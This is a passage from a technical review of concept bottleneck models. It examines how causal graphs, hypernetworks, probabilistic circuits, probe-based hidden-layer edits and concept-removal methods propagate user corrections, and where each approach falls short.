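Here $\hat{\mathbf v}'_j$ is the mixture of variable $j$'s two vectors, weighted by the first estimate of $j$, and $a_{ji}$ is the strength of the arrow from $j$ to $i$. Every arrow runs from the first set of estimates to the second, so the arrows cannot form a loop.

Training then has to thin out the arrows. Their starting strengths come from conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain one variable remains once another is known. This can differ between the two directions, so it gives a first hint about which way an arrow should point. The model drops any arrow whose strength falls below a threshold, and a penalty borrowed from CausalVAE discourages loops among the rest:

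$$\mathrm{Tr}\Big[\big(I + \tfrac{\beta}{k}\,A \circ A\big)^k\Big] - k.$$

Here $A$ is the table of arrow strengths, $A \circ A$ squares each entry, $k$ is the number of variables and $\beta$ is a constant. The trace adds up the weights of paths that return to where they started. With two variables, $\beta = 1$ and an arrow of strength 1 in each direction, the penalty is 0.5, and removing either arrow reduces it to 0. If a few weak loops remain after training, the model deletes their weakest arrows until no loops are left.

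During training, the second estimates use the true values of the other variables instead of their first estimates. The network can therefore learn the step from smoking to cancer and the step from cancer to cough separately. At test time the model chains these steps together, which Dominici and colleagues call unfolding. It keeps the first estimates for variables with no causes, then works down the graph, estimating each remaining variable from the latest estimates of its direct causes. Training with one, two or three steps of unfolding gave accuracies of 85.0%, 83.8% and 85.0% on an artificial dataset, so training on single steps seems to be enough.

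To edit variable $i$, the user fixes its value, and the model sets every $a_{ji}$ to zero so that nothing upstream can overwrite it. Checkmark, one of the test datasets, has three yes-or-no concepts, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a label $d$. The trained model recovered two rules: $c$ is the opposite of $b$, and $d$ is true when $a$ and $c$ are both true. Suppose $a$ is true and the model wrongly predicts that $b$ is false. It then also wrongly predicts that $c$ and $d$ are true. When the user corrects $b$ to true, $c$ and $d$ both switch to false, which is correct.

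Now suppose the user notices the error in $c$ instead. Correcting $c$ to false fixes $d$, but $b$ stays false, even though the model has learned that $b$ and $c$ are opposites, so $b$ must be true. This missed propagation results from treating a correction as a do-intervention.

### Arrows that describe the model

This training does not ensure that the arrows point from real causes to real effects. In dSprites, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, the experimenters made every heart on the right-hand side large, so shape helps to determine size. The model that learned its own graph had an arrow from size to shape, which is backwards. Another version, which received its graph from a causal discovery algorithm, had the correct arrow. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either model (99.44% and 99.40%), but changing a square to a heart can make the object larger only in the second.

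Something similar happened in the lipstick counterfactual, where adding lipstick also switched "attractive" and "heavy makeup" to true. This result fits the rules they extracted from the version with the discovered graph, where "attractive" depends on "wearing lipstick". In the version that learned its own graph, the arrow runs from "attractive" to "wearing lipstick", and because the graph has no loops, adding lipstick can't change "attractive". The two versions have nearly the same accuracy on the same photographs, but they would predict different effects from the same edit.

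Dominici and colleagues don't regard this as a defect. They want to show how a network reaches its predictions, and a network can infer smoking from lung cancer. They accept that retraining on the same data can produce a different graph, and suggest inspecting several trained models and picking the one with the most desirable properties, such as fairness. This approach is sensible for an auditor, who may well want to know if a model infers "attractive" from "wearing lipstick". It doesn't help someone who wants to know what lipstick does to a face, because the answer depends on which of several equally accurate models she has.

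### Weights that depend on the input

De Felice and colleagues do want arrows that match the world, and they fix the graph before training begins. Their causally reliable bottleneck model then computes each concept as a weighted sum of its direct causes. In the Asia network, the causes of dyspnea are bronchitis and "tuberculosis or lung cancer" (called "either"), so

$$p_{\text{dyspnea}} = \sigma\big(\theta_1\, p_{\text{bronchitis}} + \theta_2\, p_{\text{either}}\big),$$

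where $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. Concepts with no causes in the graph get their estimates directly from the input.

The weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ vary from patient to patient. An encoder produces a vector for dyspnea from the input, and a small network, called a hypernetwork, turns that vector into the two weights. Suppose the weight on bronchitis is 3 for one patient and 0.5 for another, and the model gives both a 20% chance of bronchitis. If a doctor confirms bronchitis in both, the sum rises by 2.4 for the first patient and by 0.4 for the second, and she can read the weights to see why the increases differ. Because the weights vary, a simple sum can also imitate complicated relationships, much as short straight lines can follow a curve.

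De Felice and colleagues prove that their model can approximate any function regardless of which graph it is given, so good accuracy is not evidence that the graph is right.

It also means that the weights don't have to describe how causes produce effects. Suppose the encoder can detect breathlessness directly in the input. The hypernetwork could then give positive weights to breathless patients and negative weights to everyone else, and the model would predict dyspnea well. But if a doctor confirmed bronchitis in a patient with negative weights, the estimate for dyspnea would fall. De Felice and colleagues claim only to approximate the results of the true equations, not to recover the equations themselves, and they consider this enough for reliable edits. It may be enough if the hypernetwork learns sensible weights. Chen and Zhao, who reran the model from its published code, made random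 corrections throughout its training, which should help. But those corrections only insert true values, so they don't train the network to handle hypothetical ones.

The model also leaves out every concept that isn't an ancestor of the label. When the label is dyspnea, it leaves out "abnormal x-ray", because an abnormal x-ray is an effect of lung disease and not a cause of dyspnea. A doctor then can't correct that concept, and no edit can change it, even though an abnormal x-ray is good evidence of the diseases that remain in the model.

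### How much the corrections helped

In their text, Dominici and colleagues report a gain of about 15 percentage points for the celebrity faces after seven corrections, and a gain of up to about 25 on concepts alone, but their plots seem to show smaller gains. The axis for all variables is marked every 5 points and the axis for concepts every 2, and the last mark on both is 10. A curve can run a little past the last mark, but a gain of 15 would normally have its own mark on the first axis, and a gain of 25 would not fit on the second. The true gains were probably nearer 10 points in both cases.

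Even a 10-point gain would be useful, but the experiment was set up in a way that favored the method. The researchers first disturbed the inputs to lower accuracy, which left more errors to correct. They then corrected concepts in the causal models in order of how many descendants each had, but corrected those in the rival models, a standard bottleneck and a concept embedding model, in order of how badly each had been predicted. Neither rival passes a correction to other concepts, so the experiment shows that passing corrections on is better than not doing so, but it can't show whether a causal graph does this better than a covariance.

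Knowing the graph also let users skip some corrections. The label for these faces was gender, which the learned model inferred from lipstick and makeup, so users could ignore concepts with no path to gender in the graph. Correcting three or four concepts improved label predictions about as much as correcting ten or eleven did in the rival models. On CIFAR-10, the standard bottleneck model performed better once users had corrected every concept. Dominici and colleagues attribute this partly to the disturbed inputs, which had also distorted the vectors their model uses for corrected concepts.

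De Felice and colleagues compared their model with a stochastic bottleneck, and theirs gained more accuracy on downstream variables from fewer corrections. They credit this partly to passing corrections down the graph, which standard models don't do, and partly to avoiding the spurious changes that a covariance can cause.

The arrows restrict which concepts can change, but this experiment is weak evidence that the restriction explains the gain. The researchers measured accuracy only downstream of the corrected concepts, so they missed most of the changes, good or bad, that a covariance model makes elsewhere. They also didn't count how often a correction made a right prediction wrong, which is the harm they attribute to spurious correlations. Their test with coloured digits is better evidence, because the correlation actually reversed in that test.

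Later comparisons were less favourable. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, which introduces a rival design called CREAM, reran both causal models. On celebrity faces, with "smiling" as the label and seven other attributes as concepts, the accuracy of De Felice and colleagues' model barely changed over the first few corrections and improved only after more than five. One possible reason is that the input-dependent weights had already determined the label, so the concepts had little influence on it, but the experiment didn't test this.

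The concept graph model of Dominici and colleagues did well on the same faces. After enough corrections, its accuracy passed the 84.5% that a linear classifier reached from the true concept values. Either its vectors carried extra information from the photograph, or it combined the concepts in ways that a linear classifier can't. Results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, depended heavily on the graph. Before any correction, the model identified the garment correctly in about 90% of pictures with a graph supplied by the researchers, but in 68% with a graph from a discovery algorithm. On the faces, the choice of graph made almost no difference before any correction (81.5% with the supplied graph and 81.7% with the discovered one).

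Neither causal model ran on the bird photographs. The concept graph model was too slow for 112 concepts, and the other can't represent the two-way links that the CREAM team had drawn between concepts. The stochastic model did run, but some corrections lowered its accuracy.

This comparison is also limited, because the team that ran it had its own model to promote, tracked only the label after corrections, and chose the graphs. But Chen and Zhao also found little difference between the stochastic model and De Felice and colleagues' model on ordinary test data. When test pictures share the correlations of the training pictures, a covariance is rarely misleading, so using arrows instead has little chance to improve the results.

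### Putting the graph and the picture together

Chen and Zhao use a neural network to estimate each concept from the picture. They store the graph and its probabilities separately, in a causal probabilistic circuit, which is a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications.

For the part of the smoking example in which smoking ($s$) causes lung cancer ($l$) and bronchitis ($b$), the circuit computes

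$$f = \sum_s P(s)\,\lambda_s \Big[\sum_l P(l \mid s)\,\lambda_l\Big]\Big[\sum_b P(b \mid s)\,\lambda_b\Big].$$

Each $\lambda$ is 1 if its value is allowed and 0 if it is ruled out. Conditioning on cancer sets the $\lambda$ for "no cancer" to 0. Smokers then contribute 0.060 and non-smokers 0.014, so the chance of smoking is 0.81, as before. A do-intervention also replaces every $P(l \mid s)$ with 1. Smokers then contribute 0.3 and non-smokers 0.7, so the chance of smoking stays at 0.30.

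The same circuit can apply either rule with almost no extra computation, so using the do-intervention for corrections was a choice. Computing an answer takes time proportional to the circuit's size, which can become enormous for densely connected graphs.

The circuit knows nothing about the particular patient, and the network knows nothing about the graph. What the model needs is the probability of each combination of concepts $a$ after the edit, given this picture $x$. By Bayes' rule,

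$$P^{\text{do}}(a \mid x) \propto P^{\text{do}}(a)\; P^{\text{do}}(x \mid a).$$

The circuit supplies the first factor. The second is the probability of this exact picture, given those concept values, if someone had made the edit.

In one special case this factor causes no trouble. If the concepts are the only direct causes of the picture, the edit doesn't change how concepts produce pictures, and the formula becomes

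$$P^{\text{do}}(a \mid x) \propto \frac{P^{\text{do}}(a)}{P(a)}\; P(a \mid x).$$

Suppose the picture is uninformative and the user sets cancer to true. The fraction is $0.30/0.06 = 5$ for smokers with cancer and $0.70/0.014 = 50$ for non-smokers with cancer. Multiplying these by the original probabilities, 0.06 and 0.014, gives 0.30 and 0.70, so the fraction exactly cancels the evidence about smoking that cancer would normally provide.

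Real pictures have other causes, such as the lighting or the scanner, and some concepts may be effects of the picture, like the label "attractive" in CelebA, which is an annotator's reaction to a photograph. The exact answer would then require a model of how pictures look after interventions, and nobody has such pictures to train it on. Many image generators also can't compute the probability of a given picture, because they only produce samples.

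Part of this difficulty is avoidable when the edit is a correction. A correction doesn't change the patient or the picture, so there is no need to estimate what would happen if they were different. Updating the other concepts by conditioning on the corrected one would still require the joint probabilities of the concepts given the picture. Chen and Zhao's network doesn't provide these because it estimates each concept separately, but a developer could learn them from ordinary data.

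Chen and Zhao settle for an approximation. They multiply the two distributions that they do have, each raised to a power:

$$\tilde P(a \mid x) \propto P_{\text{network}}(a \mid x)^{\,1-\alpha}\; P_{\text{circuit}}(a)^{\,\alpha}.$$

The first is the network's estimate with the user's value inserted, and the second is the circuit's distribution after the do-intervention. The weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0, where the circuit has no effect, to 1, where the result depends only on the circuit and the user's edits.

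Suppose the network gives a patient a 10% chance of bronchitis, and a doctor reports that the patient smokes. The circuit gives smokers a 60% chance. With $\alpha = 0.3$ the combined estimate is about 20%, and with $\alpha = 0.9$ it is about 54%.

Chen and Zhao use the product only after an edit. Before that, the model estimates the concepts from the network alone. The first edit therefore pulls every unedited concept towards the circuit's estimates, including concepts that the edit shouldn't affect. Suppose the graph contains only smoking, cancer and cough, and the network gives a patient a 5% chance of smoking. When a user sets cancer to true, the circuit's estimate for smoking is the base rate of 30%, and with $\alpha = 0.9$ the model's estimate rises from 5% to 26%. Setting cancer to false would raise it by the same amount, so the rise is a collateral change, even though the model was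 designed to respect the causal graph. With $\alpha = 0.3$ the estimate rises only to 9%.

### Upside-down digits and faces

The method's most striking results come from images that the network classified poorly. Chen and Zhao tested models on adding pairs of handwritten digits, then turned the test images upside down, which reduced the network's accuracy on single digits from over 92% to below 20%. After users corrected one digit, the circuit model's accuracy on the sum was 23 percentage points higher than the next best model's. On upside-down faces, where accuracy on single attributes had fallen to about 50%, it led by 24 points after two corrections.

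The digits were an easy test for the graph because the experimenters had made the second digit one higher than the first in 80% of pairs (with 0 following 9). Once a user has corrected the first digit, a model can get the second right 80% of the time by adding one, without using the image.

Chen and Zhao fixed $\alpha$ at 0.9 for these rotated pictures. When they tried other values, accuracy kept rising as $\alpha$ increased to 1, so the best policy for an upside-down picture was to ignore it and rely on the corrections and the graph. That policy is reasonable if someone knows that the picture is unreadable, as the experimenters did here. For pictures that they had altered subtly to fool the network, the best values of $\alpha$ were between 0.7 and 0.9, so the network's estimates were still useful.

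On ordinary pictures, the best weight was 0.3, and the advantage nearly vanished. That weight still beat a weight of 0 even though the network's estimates were almost perfect, so the graph helped a little. The circuit model performed best on the digits at every number of corrections, and slightly better than the others on Asia and Sachs. De Felice and colleagues' model was slightly better on the faces.

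Chen and Zhao's mathematical analysis supports the same conclusion. They derive an upper bound on the model's error after an edit. The bound is smaller than for a model without the causal circuit if the circuit's distribution is closer to the truth than the network's. A smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error, but the condition makes sense because a graph helps most when the image gives the network the least information.

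A hospital would need a way to choose $\alpha$ for each scan, because 0.9 is too high for a clear scan and 0.3 is too low for a ruined one. Chen and Zhao suggest raising $\alpha$ when a detector flags a scan as unlike the training data, but they haven't tried this.

### Why blocking gives exactly zero

To measure how strongly one concept influences another inside a model, researchers use the causal concept effect. They set the first concept to true, then to false, and average the difference in the second over many inputs:

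$$\text{effect of } i \text{ on } j = \mathbb{E}\big[P(v_j = 1 \mid do(v_i = 1)) - P(v_j = 1 \mid do(v_i = 0))\big].$$

In the four-concept example, smoking raises the chance of a cough from 21.2% to 32%, an effect of 10.8 percentage points that passes entirely through lung cancer. The blocking test holds the concepts in between fixed, here lung cancer, and measures the effect again. Smokers and non-smokers then cough equally often, so the effect is zero. Dominici and colleagues report the effect after blocking as a percentage of the effect before blocking.

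Their causal models and De Felice and colleagues' model all score exactly zero because, once a user has fixed cancer, the calculation for cough contains no term that depends on smoking. Dominici and colleagues say that the information stops "by design", so any other score would have meant a mistake in the code. The test is a useful check of the software, but it provides no evidence about faces or patients.

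The percentages also hide how little there was to block. These are the effects on the celebrity faces, in percentage points:

| Model | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 5.58 | 5.46 |
| Concept embeddings | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Causal, discovered graph | 1.24 | 0.00 |
| Causal, learned graph | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The concept embedding model's score of 106% reflects a change of 0.06 points in a quantity that varied by about half a point between training runs, so it is weak evidence that blocking backfired. In the causal model with the learned graph, the chosen concept had almost no effect even before blocking.

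A more serious problem is that blocking covers only the named concepts. In De Felice and colleagues' hiring example, the encoder computes a vector from the whole photograph, and the weights for "should be hired" come from that vector. The encoder could pick up attractiveness from the face and adjust those weights without going through the concept "attractive". Switching the concept on and off leaves the photograph unchanged, so the test would still give zero, and a company could not use that result to show that its hiring model ignores looks. The concept graph model has a similar gap, because the vector that stands for a corrected concept also comes from the picture. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* criticises both designs for not measuring how much their predictions depend on these residual channels.

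### Hidden causes, loops and missing concepts

All three designs can go wrong if two concepts share a cause that is missing from the graph. Chen and Zhao assume that there are no such causes, and De Felice and colleagues leave them to future work. Suppose a hospital never recorded smoking, and a developer accounts for the correlation between lung cancer and bronchitis with an arrow from cancer to bronchitis. When a user asks what would happen if a patient developed cancer, the estimated probability of bronchitis rises from 39% to 54%, though it should not change. A missing cause isn't a problem for the concept graph model if users ask only how the model makes predictions, but it becomes one if a doctor reads the answer as a statement about her patient.

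None of the models can handle loops either. Pain disturbs sleep, and poor sleep makes pain worse, but a model that works from causes to effects has to start with one of them. The concept graph model deletes the weaker arrow, so editing one concept may change the other, but not vice versa. Dominici and colleagues say that keeping such loops would require special unfolding methods.

Passing an edit along a causal graph requires someone to supply the graph. Chen and Zhao drew theirs by hand for five facial attributes, which would be much harder for the 112 concepts in CUB. Dominici and colleagues used a discovery algorithm, but it was too slow for the concepts in CIFAR-10, so on that dataset they could test only the version of their method that learns the arrows itself.

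Chen and Zhao also assume that the concepts contain everything in the picture that matters for the label. They ensured this for the faces by defining the label as the combination of the five attributes, so correcting all five determines the answer. A radiologist's list of findings will rarely be that complete. The other two designs handle incomplete lists by letting extra information from the picture through the same channel that their blocking tests can't detect.

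## Editing the hidden layers of an ordinary network

An ordinary network has no list of concepts to overwrite, so Laguna and colleagues look for a hidden vector that is close to the original but gives the desired probe readings. The effect on the other concepts depends on how we measure "close", and we can calculate it exactly using just two linear probes.

### The search for a nearby vector

Let $h$ be the original hidden vector, $q$ the probe and $c'$ the list of desired concept values. The search looks for the vector $h'$ that minimises

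$$\lambda\,L\big(q(h'),\,c'\big)+d(h,h').$$

The penalty $L$ grows as the probe readings move away from the desired values, $d$ is the distance from the original vector, and $\lambda$ sets how much the readings matter compared with the distance. The search starts at $h$ and takes small steps that lower the total.

Laguna and colleagues found that supplying true concept values in this way improved the label predictions of ordinary networks on simulated data and on photographs of animals and birds, but not on two large sets of chest x-rays. They suggest that the x-ray networks may not have relied much on the named findings, which would explain why editing those findings didn't help.

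One remedy is to retrain the layers above the edited one so that setting concepts to their true values lowers the label error. In tests on x-rays, edits worked better after this retraining than in a standard bottleneck model. On simulated data, retraining still helped when only about 50 cases had concept labels. Retraining doesn't change the hidden vectors or the probe, so it affects how an edit changes the label but not how the edit changes other concepts.

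### Which concepts move with the edited one

A linear probe computes the logit of concept $i$ from the hidden layer $h$ as $\ell_i = w_i\cdot h + b_i$, where $w_i$ is the concept's direction. Suppose two concepts have directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6 between them. We can choose axes so that $w_1=(1,0)$ and $w_2=(0.6,0.8)$, and ignore the remaining dimensions. An edit that adds a vector $\delta$ to $h$ changes the two logits by $w_1\cdot\delta$ and $w_2\cdot\delta$.

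To raise the first logit by 3, the first coordinate of $\delta$ has to be 3. The shortest edit that does this is $\delta=(3,0)$, and it changes the second logit by

$$w_2\cdot\delta = 0.6\times 3 = 1.8.$$

If concept 2's probability was 0.27, it is now 0.69. The calculation doesn't depend on whether concept 1 causes concept 2, or even on how often the two occur together. It is also symmetric, so raising the second logit by 3 raises the first by 1.8.

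Suppose the user wants concept 2 to stay where it is. The edit must then also satisfy $0.6\,\delta_1+0.8\,\delta_2=0$, which gives $\delta=(3,-2.25)$. Its length is

$$\sqrt{3^2+2.25^2}=3.75.$$

If the cosine between the two probes is $\rho$, the edit that isolates one concept has length $3/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which becomes large when the probes are nearly parallel. At a cosine of 0.95, the length is 9.6, and the edit may produce a hidden vector unlike any that occurred in training.

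Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, but real hidden vectors vary more in some directions than in others. Let $\Sigma$ be their covariance matrix. We can measure the squared length of an edit as $\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ instead, which makes a step count as long if hidden vectors rarely vary in that direction. To minimise this while keeping $w_1\cdot\delta=3$, we set the gradient of the squared length proportional to the gradient of the constraint. This gives $\Sigma^{-1}\delta=\mu w_1$ for some number $\mu$, so $\delta=\mu\Sigma w_1$, and the constraint fixes $\mu$:

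$$\delta=\frac{3\,\Sigma w_1}{w_1^{\top}\Sigma w_1}.$$

The second logit therefore changes by

$$w_2\cdot\delta = 3\,\frac{w_2^{\top}\Sigma w_1}{w_1^{\top}\Sigma w_1}=3\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_1,\ell_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell_1)}.$$

The last fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts $\ell_2$ from $\ell_1$. It is also the factor by which a stochastic bottleneck model moves a correlated logit, so with this distance the probe-based edit becomes Gaussian conditioning.

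The slope depends on the data. If both coordinates of $h$ have variance 1 and their correlation is $r$, the slope is $0.6+0.8r$.

| How the edit is chosen | Edit | Ordinary length | Change in concept 2's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | (3, 0) | 3.00 | +1.8 |
| Shortest with concept 2 held fixed | (3, −2.25) | 3.75 | 0 |
| Weighted by covariance, $r=0.5$ | (3, 1.5) | 3.35 | +3.0 |
| Weighted by covariance, $r=-0.75$ | (3, −2.25) | 3.75 | 0 |

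When $r$ is −0.75, the two logits are uncorrelated in the data even though their probes overlap. The weighted edit then leaves concept 2 unchanged without needing a constraint to do so, while the plain shortest edit still raises it by 1.8. That rise would be a collateral change however the edit is interpreted.

The weighted distance is the best of these choices for a correction, because a correction requires conditioning. But $\Sigma$ has the same weakness as a global covariance between concepts. It moves concept 2's logit by the same amount no matter how clearly the x-ray shows that concept.

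To make a hypothetical change, the user needs a causal graph as well as a distance. They have to work out the other concepts' values from the graph and pass them to the search as targets in $c'$.

Laguna and colleagues use the same procedure to correct wrong predictions and to change predictions that were already correct. In one example, correcting a few concepts changes the predicted label of a photograph from "otter" to the correct label, "grizzly bear". In another, they edit the concepts for a correctly classified photograph of a grizzly bear until the network classifies it as a polar bear.

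### How hard the search pulls

The experiments used the model's own prediction for each unedited concept as that concept's target. The value of $\lambda$ determines how closely the search keeps to these targets.

We can calculate the effect for the two probes above if we replace the penalty with a squared error on the logits and use squared distance. With equal weight on the readings and the distance, the first logit rises by 1.35 instead of the requested 3, and the second rises by 0.49. With ten times as much weight on the readings, the first rises by 2.61 and the second by 0.21. The second concept, which should stay fixed, moves 37% as much as the first in the weak edit and 8% as much in the strong edit. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ to get better labels therefore also changes how much correlated concepts move, perhaps without noticing.

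In tests by Laguna and colleagues, larger values of $\lambda$ improved the labels more. But on simulated data, most edited vectors stayed near the originals at a $\lambda$ of 0.2, while many fell outside the originals' range at 0.4. Laguna and colleagues used 0.8 in their main experiments, which they chose as an average case without tuning. The upper layers were not trained on such unusual vectors, so better average accuracy is limited evidence that the prediction for a single patient is reliable.

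When Laguna and colleagues instead measured distance by the angle between vectors, edits to networks without retraining worked less well on the simulated data and slightly harmed the label predictions on the animals. They suspect that the distance should suit the network's hidden layer, but they did not try the obvious candidate of a distance weighted by covariance. They also plotted only the label predictions, so their curves don't show how far the readings for unedited concepts moved.

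Edits were more effective with nonlinear probes than with linear ones. With a nonlinear probe, the directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ change from one hidden vector to the next, so the same edit can move concept 2 a lot for one patient and very little for another.

### Running the concept layer backwards

A developer who can choose the architecture can design the hidden layer so that edits spread only to permitted concepts. CREAM, the design from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, gives each concept its own hidden numbers. It removes connections so that a concept's logit depends only on that concept's numbers and those of its parents in a graph the developer supplies.

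Take a model of clothing pictures in which "clothes" is the parent of "tops". Each has a single hidden number, $e_1$ for clothes and $e_2$ for tops, and in this invented example the logits are

$$\ell_{\text{clothes}}=2e_1-1,\qquad \ell_{\text{tops}}=0.5e_1+e_2-1.$$

With $e_1=0.2$ and $e_2=0.6$, the model assigns probabilities of 0.35 to "clothes" and 0.43 to "tops". If a user sets "clothes" to 0.95, the model converts this probability to a logit of 2.94 and solves the first equation for $e_1$, which gives 1.97. It then runs forward again with the new $e_1$ and the old $e_2$, and the probability of "tops" rises to 0.64. If the user had edited "tops" instead, the model would have changed $e_2$, and "clothes" would have stayed at 0.35.

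This resembles the three-step counterfactual, but CREAM doesn't cut the edited concept off from its parents. It attributes the whole change to the concept's own number, which has the same effect on the other concepts as cutting it off would. One pass reaches only a concept's direct children, since each concept uses its parents' numbers but not its grandparents'. For deeper graphs, the procedure repeats the backward and forward passes.

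The backward step works only under certain conditions:

- The concept values must be soft. A hard value of 1 could have come from any logit above zero, so the model can't recover the logit.
- Each concept must have exactly one hidden number. With several, many combinations would give the same logit. Limiting them to one costs a little accuracy.
- The graph must be sparse. In a fully connected layer, one can invert all the logits together, but the result is a vector that reproduces every old concept value along with the edit, so nothing propagates.

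Another problem is that CREAM's hidden numbers can't be negative, because they come from a function that replaces negative values with zero. In the example above, a user who sets "clothes" to 0.05 needs an $e_1$ of −0.97. The model uses 0 instead, so the forward pass gives "clothes" a probability of 0.27 rather than the user's 0.05. The paper notes that a function that allows negative values would avoid this.

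Published results for this procedure are discouraging. In two versions of the clothing dataset, the researchers first edited the concepts that reach the label only through other concepts, such as "clothes". Label accuracy hardly changed until they edited concepts directly connected to the label, and then it rose. They attributed this partly to the inversion problems and partly to weak connections between concepts, because each concept seemed to depend mostly on its own hidden number and very little on its parents'. For now, they recommend editing the directly connected concepts.

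The test was hard for any propagation method. CREAM's concept accuracy in the main experiments on these datasets was 98% to 99%, so there were few mistakes to correct, and knowing that an item is clothing doesn't identify the kind of clothing. Label accuracy also doesn't measure whether the estimate for "tops" improved. The weak connections are still a concern. Drawing an arrow allows a network to use a relation, but the network may not learn to use it if it can read the child concept directly from the picture. Training on edited examples, in which the parent's value is correct and the child's own evidence is poor, might teach it to.

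### Removing one of two correlated concepts

Removing a concept, like other edits, can change other concepts whose probe directions are not orthogonal to its own. The simplest linear method is to train a probe for the unwanted concept and subtract from every hidden vector its component along the probe's direction. With the two probes from before and hidden vectors centred on zero, removing concept 1 turns $(h_1,h_2)$ into $(0,h_2)$. This changes the second logit from $0.6h_1+0.8h_2$ to $0.8h_2$. If the two coordinates vary equally and independently, the second logit's variance falls by 36%.

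Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that even a well-trained probe can have this overlap, although a perfect probe without it exists. They considered a hidden layer in which some units carry only the unwanted concept and others carry only the main task. The concept units are enough to classify every case correctly, but a standard linear probe will also use the task units if they help predict the concept in the cases that are hardest to classify.

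Training a probe favours a wide margin, where the margin is the distance from the probe's boundary to the nearest case. Suppose we want to remove gender from a hiring model in which the first coordinate carries gender and the second carries profession. Two women are at $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, and two men are at $(-1,-1)$ and $(-3,1)$. The first coordinate alone separates the women from the men with a margin of 1. The sum of the two coordinates separates them with a margin of 1.41, so training favours a probe that uses the sum, even though that probe relies partly on profession.

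Removing the direction of that probe moves the woman at $(1,1)$ and the man at $(-1,-1)$ to $(0,0)$. The other woman moves to $(2,-2)$ and the other man to $(-2,2)$. This damages both concepts. The woman who started at $(1,1)$ and the man who started at $(-3,1)$ had the same profession value, but now hers is 0 and his is 2. Gender can no longer be read from the two people at $(0,0)$, but it can still be read from the other two. The usual response is to train another probe and remove its direction too. In this example, that moves all four people to $(0,0)$, so their positions can no longer be used to predict profession.

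Experiments on language models confirmed this. In one task, the concept to remove was the presence of negation words, which often occurred with the label "contradicts". As Kumar and colleagues increased the correlation between label and concept, repeated removal took away more of the information needed for the task, until the classifier was guessing at random. When they started from a classifier that did not use the concept, removal either made it less accurate or made it start using the concept. Another method, which trains the network so that a probe cannot detect the concept, often left about as much of the concept as ordinary training did.

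These results also undermine a common test for whether a network uses a concept, which is to remove the concept and see if accuracy falls. Accuracy can also fall because the removal took out part of a correlated concept that the network was using.

A developer does have some choice about what a removal preserves. Instead of subtracting along $w_1$, she can subtract along any direction $v$ for which $w_1\cdot v=1$:

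$$h' = h-(w_1\cdot h)\,v.$$

The first probe then gives the same reading for everyone, whatever $v$ is. With $v=(1,-0.75)$, the second logit doesn't change. But if that logit correlates with concept 1, anyone who reads it can still guess concept 1 better than chance. With $v=\Sigma w_1/(w_1^{\top}\Sigma w_1)$, the direction of the covariance-weighted edit, no linear probe's reading of $h'$ correlates with the old first logit. However, this edit also removes the part of concept 2 that one could have predicted from concept 1. When the logits are correlated, no choice of $v$ can both preserve concept 2 and hide concept 1.

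### Keeping other information out during training

Retraining offers another way to reduce the overlap. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) observe in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that ordinary concept training requires each concept's unit to encode its concept, but lets it encode other things too. In the extreme, the unit for "yellow wing" could encode the whole picture and still predict yellow wings perfectly, so editing that unit would change far more than the wing.

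They add a penalty for any part of a unit's value that can't be predicted from its concept's label. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the unit towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. To edit the concept, a user sets the unit to one of these two values and doesn't need the percentile rule.

To measure the unwanted content, Almudévar and colleagues left some known factors out of the concept list and tested how much information the concept units carried about them beyond what the true concepts did. On MPI3D, a set of pictures of objects on a robot arm, knowing the values of a standard bottleneck model's units removed 28% of the uncertainty about the arm's horizontal position. With the strongest penalty, it removed none. The standard model's units also carried information about the arm's vertical position, which was irrelevant to the label, and even a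 light penalty removed that information.

The method preserves the listed concepts but discards whatever the list leaves out. On the bird photographs, the strongest penalty lowered concept accuracy only from 96.3% to 95.8%, while label accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. On MPI3D, label accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, because the listed concepts carry little information about the label and the standard model had been relying on the extra content. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this loss is not a defect, since the earlier accuracy depended on information that the concept names did not describe.

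Edits generally became more effective. On CIFAR-10 and the bird photographs, correcting many concepts in a standard bottleneck model could increase its label error. When users corrected only some of the concepts, models with a light or moderate penalty gained the most. On the animal photographs, where little extra information had leaked, all the designs performed about equally.

When a user edits a unit cleaned in this way, the unit can't change another concept as well. If the developer wants the edit to change correlated concepts, she still has to add a rule for that, but she can now choose the rule instead of having the overlap between units determine it.

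### When the residual channel should have moved

Developers who want to keep information that the listed concepts don't cover usually put it in a residual channel. CREAM and most similar models hold this channel fixed during an edit. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that holding the channel fixed can make a truthful correction arbitrarily harmful.

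Their proof constructs a small example. A listed concept $c$ and an unlisted factor $u$ are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the quantity to predict is

$$y=c+bu,$$

where $b$ is a number greater than 1. The model's predicted concept $\hat c$ is wrong with probability $p$. Its residual channel doesn't store $u$ directly. It stores $r$, which is 0 if $\hat c$ and $u$ are equal and 1 if they differ. The label predictor can recover $u$ by comparing $r$ with the concept value it receives, so before any edit it always gets $u$ right. Its only mistakes come from $\hat c$, and its average squared error is $p$.

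Suppose $b=10$, $c=1$ and $u=0$, so the correct answer is 1. The model wrongly predicts $\hat c=0$. Since $\hat c$ and $u$ are equal, the residual $r$ is 0. The label predictor computes $u=0$ from these values and outputs 0, for a squared error of 1. A user then corrects the concept to 1, but the residual stays at 0, which still means "equal". The label predictor now computes $u=1$ and outputs 11, for a squared error of 100.

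The same thing happens in every case that the user corrects, so the average squared error rises from $p$ to $b^2p$. With $p = 5\%$ and $b = 10$, it rises from 0.05 to 5. Because $b$ can be arbitrarily large, the error has no upper limit.

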